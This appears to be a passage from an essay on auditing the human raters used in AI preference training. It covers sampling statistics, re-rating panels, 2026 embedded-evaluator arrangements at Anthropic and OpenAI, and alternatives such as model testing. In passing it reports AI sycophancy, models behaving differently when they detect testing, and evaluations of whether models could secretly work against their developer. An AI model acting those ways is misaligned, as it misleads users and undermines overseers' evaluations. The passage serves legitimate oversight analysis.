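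The auditor needs every version of the instructions, with its date. If raters made most of their judgements in March and the developer hands over guidelines from June, the raters may have used a different version. A developer could make its history hard to falsify by publishing a hash of each version on the day it took effect. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one word produces a different code. The code reveals nothing useful about the text, but the auditor can later check that a document matches it. Shen and colleagues suggest a related method for proving which data went into a model. They note that it fails when two texts differ slightly but mean the same thing. For instructions, this sensitivity is an advantage because a slight change in wording can matter.

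Written instructions don't include what a manager said on a call, so the auditor would also need to talk to raters. It should choose them at random and speak to them without the vendor present. The auditor would learn more by showing each rater a few AI replies and asking which is better and why than by asking whether they followed the guidelines, because many would say yes out of duty. If eleven of fifteen raters mention a rule that appears in no document, the rule probably exists. Raters would need a written release from their confidentiality agreements, and some would still worry about losing work.

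Finally, the auditor could have new raters redo some of the original comparisons, following the written instructions. Disagreement between the old and new ratings proves little by itself, because careful people often disagree, so it helps to use two new panels and compare them with each other. Suppose they agree with each other on 80% of 500 comparisons, but each agrees with the original ratings on only 65%. That gap is far too large to be chance in a sample of that size, so the original raters were probably following something besides the written instructions, or had different backgrounds from those the developer described. The auditor would have to include comparisons that the developer threw away, because a filter like NVIDIA's leaves the easy cases.

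Re-rating is the most expensive of these checks when the work needs specialists. At $150 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, hiring two one-doctor panels to rate 500 comparisons each would cost $25,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a nonprofit auditor.

### One check worked through

Suppose a developer says that 30% of its raters hold a professional licence. An auditor draws 100 raters at random from the full list, looks them up in the public registers and finds 18 with a licence.

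If the claim were true, the auditor would expect about 30. Random samples vary, and the typical variation, called the standard error, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The result is 12 points below the claim, which is 12 / 4.6, or about 2.6 standard errors. A sample with 18 or fewer licensed raters would turn up less than once in 200 tries if the true share were 30%. The auditor can be fairly confident that the true share is lower, most likely somewhere between 12% and 27%.

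This doesn't yet prove that the developer lied, because some licences may have lapsed since the project ended, or the developer may have counted foreign licences that the auditor couldn't look up. Unresolved cases can change the result considerably. If 20 of the 100 raters couldn't be matched to any register, the auditor has 18 licences among the 80 it could check. That is 22.5%, only about 1.5 standard errors below the claim, a gap that chance could easily explain. Developers should therefore have to record each rater's licence number and the body that issued it.

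The auditor also has to allow for the number of claims it checks. If it tests 20 claims of this kind and all are true, it still has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one shortfall this large. A sensible response to a suspicious result is to draw a second sample before publishing anything.

A sample of 100 raters is too small to reliably detect a modest exaggeration. If a developer claimed that 30% of its raters were licensed and the true share were 25%, the auditor would expect to find 25 licensed raters in the sample, only 1.1 standard errors below the claim. The auditor would need to sample about 640 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the whole pool were only 40 raters, like InstructGPT's, the auditor could check all of them.

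The auditor should first compare the developer's list of raters with payroll, because even a perfect random sample will give a false answer if the list leaves out the least qualified raters. Sampling from the list also checks the raters but not their work, so to test the share of judgements made by matched raters, the auditor would have to draw judgements at random and look up who made each one.

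### What outside evaluators can see now

Checks like these need access to company records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which shows that close access is possible. So far, none of the published arrangements mentions rater records.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture.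 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

A METR researcher could presumably ask an Anthropic employee which vendors supply its raters. But METR's work is about severe risks from advanced AI, not how Anthropic collects preference comparisons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things evaluators will monitor: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also gives training information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, so it might well object to a report that described its rubrics.

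METR's first major report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how this can limit an auditor. It gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. An auditor's report on raters could need fewer removals, because a finding such as "18 of 100 raters held a licence" doesn't help a competitor build a model.

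OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November. The company's list of what they may receive, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it.

| Evaluator | What it will assess at OpenAI | Likely access to rater records |
|---|---|---|
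| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether training encouraged this | Perhaps some rubrics or comparisons, as part of "relevant training data" |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Training outputs and monitoring records, but no mention of raters |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Selected tests and transcripts, but no mention of raters |
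| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No mention of raters |

Apollo comes closest, because a rubric that rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes would bear directly on whether training encouraged subversion. But Apollo would have no obvious reason to ask whether the people who wrote it were well paid or held the right degrees.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce's staff can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Those terms would hamper an audit of raters, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and the complete version of its findings goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

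According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Otherwise, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it, but not what the employee said. If the same rule applied to interviews with raters, a developer could keep an oral instruction out of the report by declining to confirm it.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics also said that none of the evaluators can use OpenAI's internal Slack, and that Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Without access to Slack, an auditor could miss some of the guidance Project Lily's raters received.

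All these arrangements are new, and their terms could change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that their funding is unsettled. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A small part of that money would pay for many checks on raters, if the work's scope included them.

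Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law resembles California's and New York's, which concentrate on safety frameworks and serious incidents. Auditors will therefore probably examine rater records only where a developer's safety claims depend on them, for example if the developer says that trained biologists judged its model's answers about dangerous viruses. If legislators wanted auditors to check rater records more broadly, they would have to add that requirement.

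### Testing the model or the data instead

The strongest rival proposal is that a regulator could test the chatbot instead of requiring disclosure about its raters, since users are affected by what a chatbot does rather than by who trained it. Outsiders can do this without the developer's permission and without collecting anyone's personal data. A test also measures the combined effect of the raters, the instructions, the AI graders and every later adjustment. If a chatbot gives excellent medical answers, a patient has little reason to care that only 18% of its raters held a licence. Shen and colleagues' point about weighting supports this view, because a developer can correct for a skewed pool of raters during training.

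Testing can also reveal problems that no record of the raters would show. Even when raters are well qualified and well instructed, training can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty, and a model that optimises too hard for an imperfect reward can get worse at what the raters wanted.

But testers find mainly what they look for, so they could miss a hidden preference for one company's software. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Finally, someone has to judge the answers. A test of medical advice, for example, needs doctors or rubrics that doctors wrote, so anyone relying on the test should ask the tester who those doctors were, what they were told and how often they agreed, just as they would ask a developer about its raters.

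A second alternative is to analyse the preference comparisons themselves, which can help explain problems found by testing models' behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research on sycophancy in chatbots that used both approaches. Perez and colleagues tested models' behaviour and found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants, then examined existing preference data. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, which pointed to one cause of the sycophancy.

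An auditor could do something similar by replacing the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with features it can measure:

log-odds that raters prefer A = b₁ × (extra length of A) + b₂ × (extra flattery in A)

It would then find the values of b₁ and b₂ that best fit the raters' choices. If b₂ is 0.4 and one reply contains one more unit of flattery than another of the same length, raters choose the more flattering reply about 60% of the time. If b₂ is zero, flattery makes no difference to their choices. The fitted values measure what the raters rewarded, regardless of the instructions they were given.

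The result depends on measuring the right features. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that standard tools for scoring emotion in text may give similar marks to a measured therapeutic reply and to one that simply validates whatever the user says, so an auditor using them could miss the difference. If flattering replies are also more accurate on average, an auditor whose formula has no term for accuracy will confuse flattery with accuracy.

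Auditors often can't explain patterns in preference data from the data alone, either. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available to researchers normally contain the prompt, the replies and the choice, often with a time. Rater identifiers are unreliable, and records of workload, breaks and how tasks were assigned are usually missing. Suppose b₂ is 0.4 overall. With vendor records, an auditor might find that it is 0.8 for one vendor and zero for an equally large one, then read the first vendor's instructions to find out why. Without those records, the auditor would know only that raters favored flattery overall.

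| Problem | Rater records | Preference data | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters lack the licences the developer claims | Reveal it | Don't reveal it | Reveal it only indirectly, if answers are worse |
| Raters favour flattery without being told to | Probably miss it | Reveal it | Reveal it |
| Instructions favour one company's software | Reveal it | Reveal it if enough prompts concern software | Reveal it only if someone tests for it |
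| Training exaggerates a slight preference | Miss it | Miss it | Reveal it |
| Raters work many unpaid hours | Reveal it | Miss it | Miss it |

Testing is the better place to start for someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot is safe or accurate. For that purpose, rater records matter mainly when a test finds something that needs explaining. But testing can't replace those records for finding out whether the developer told the truth about its raters and treated them fairly, or whose opinions it used to settle a moral dispute.

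Analysing preference data is a limited alternative to disclosure. Commercial developers keep most of this data private, and it is more valuable to competitors than a list of vendors. An auditor trusted with 100,000 comparisons could also be trusted with the contracts and instructions under which they were made, and would need those documents to interpret the findings.
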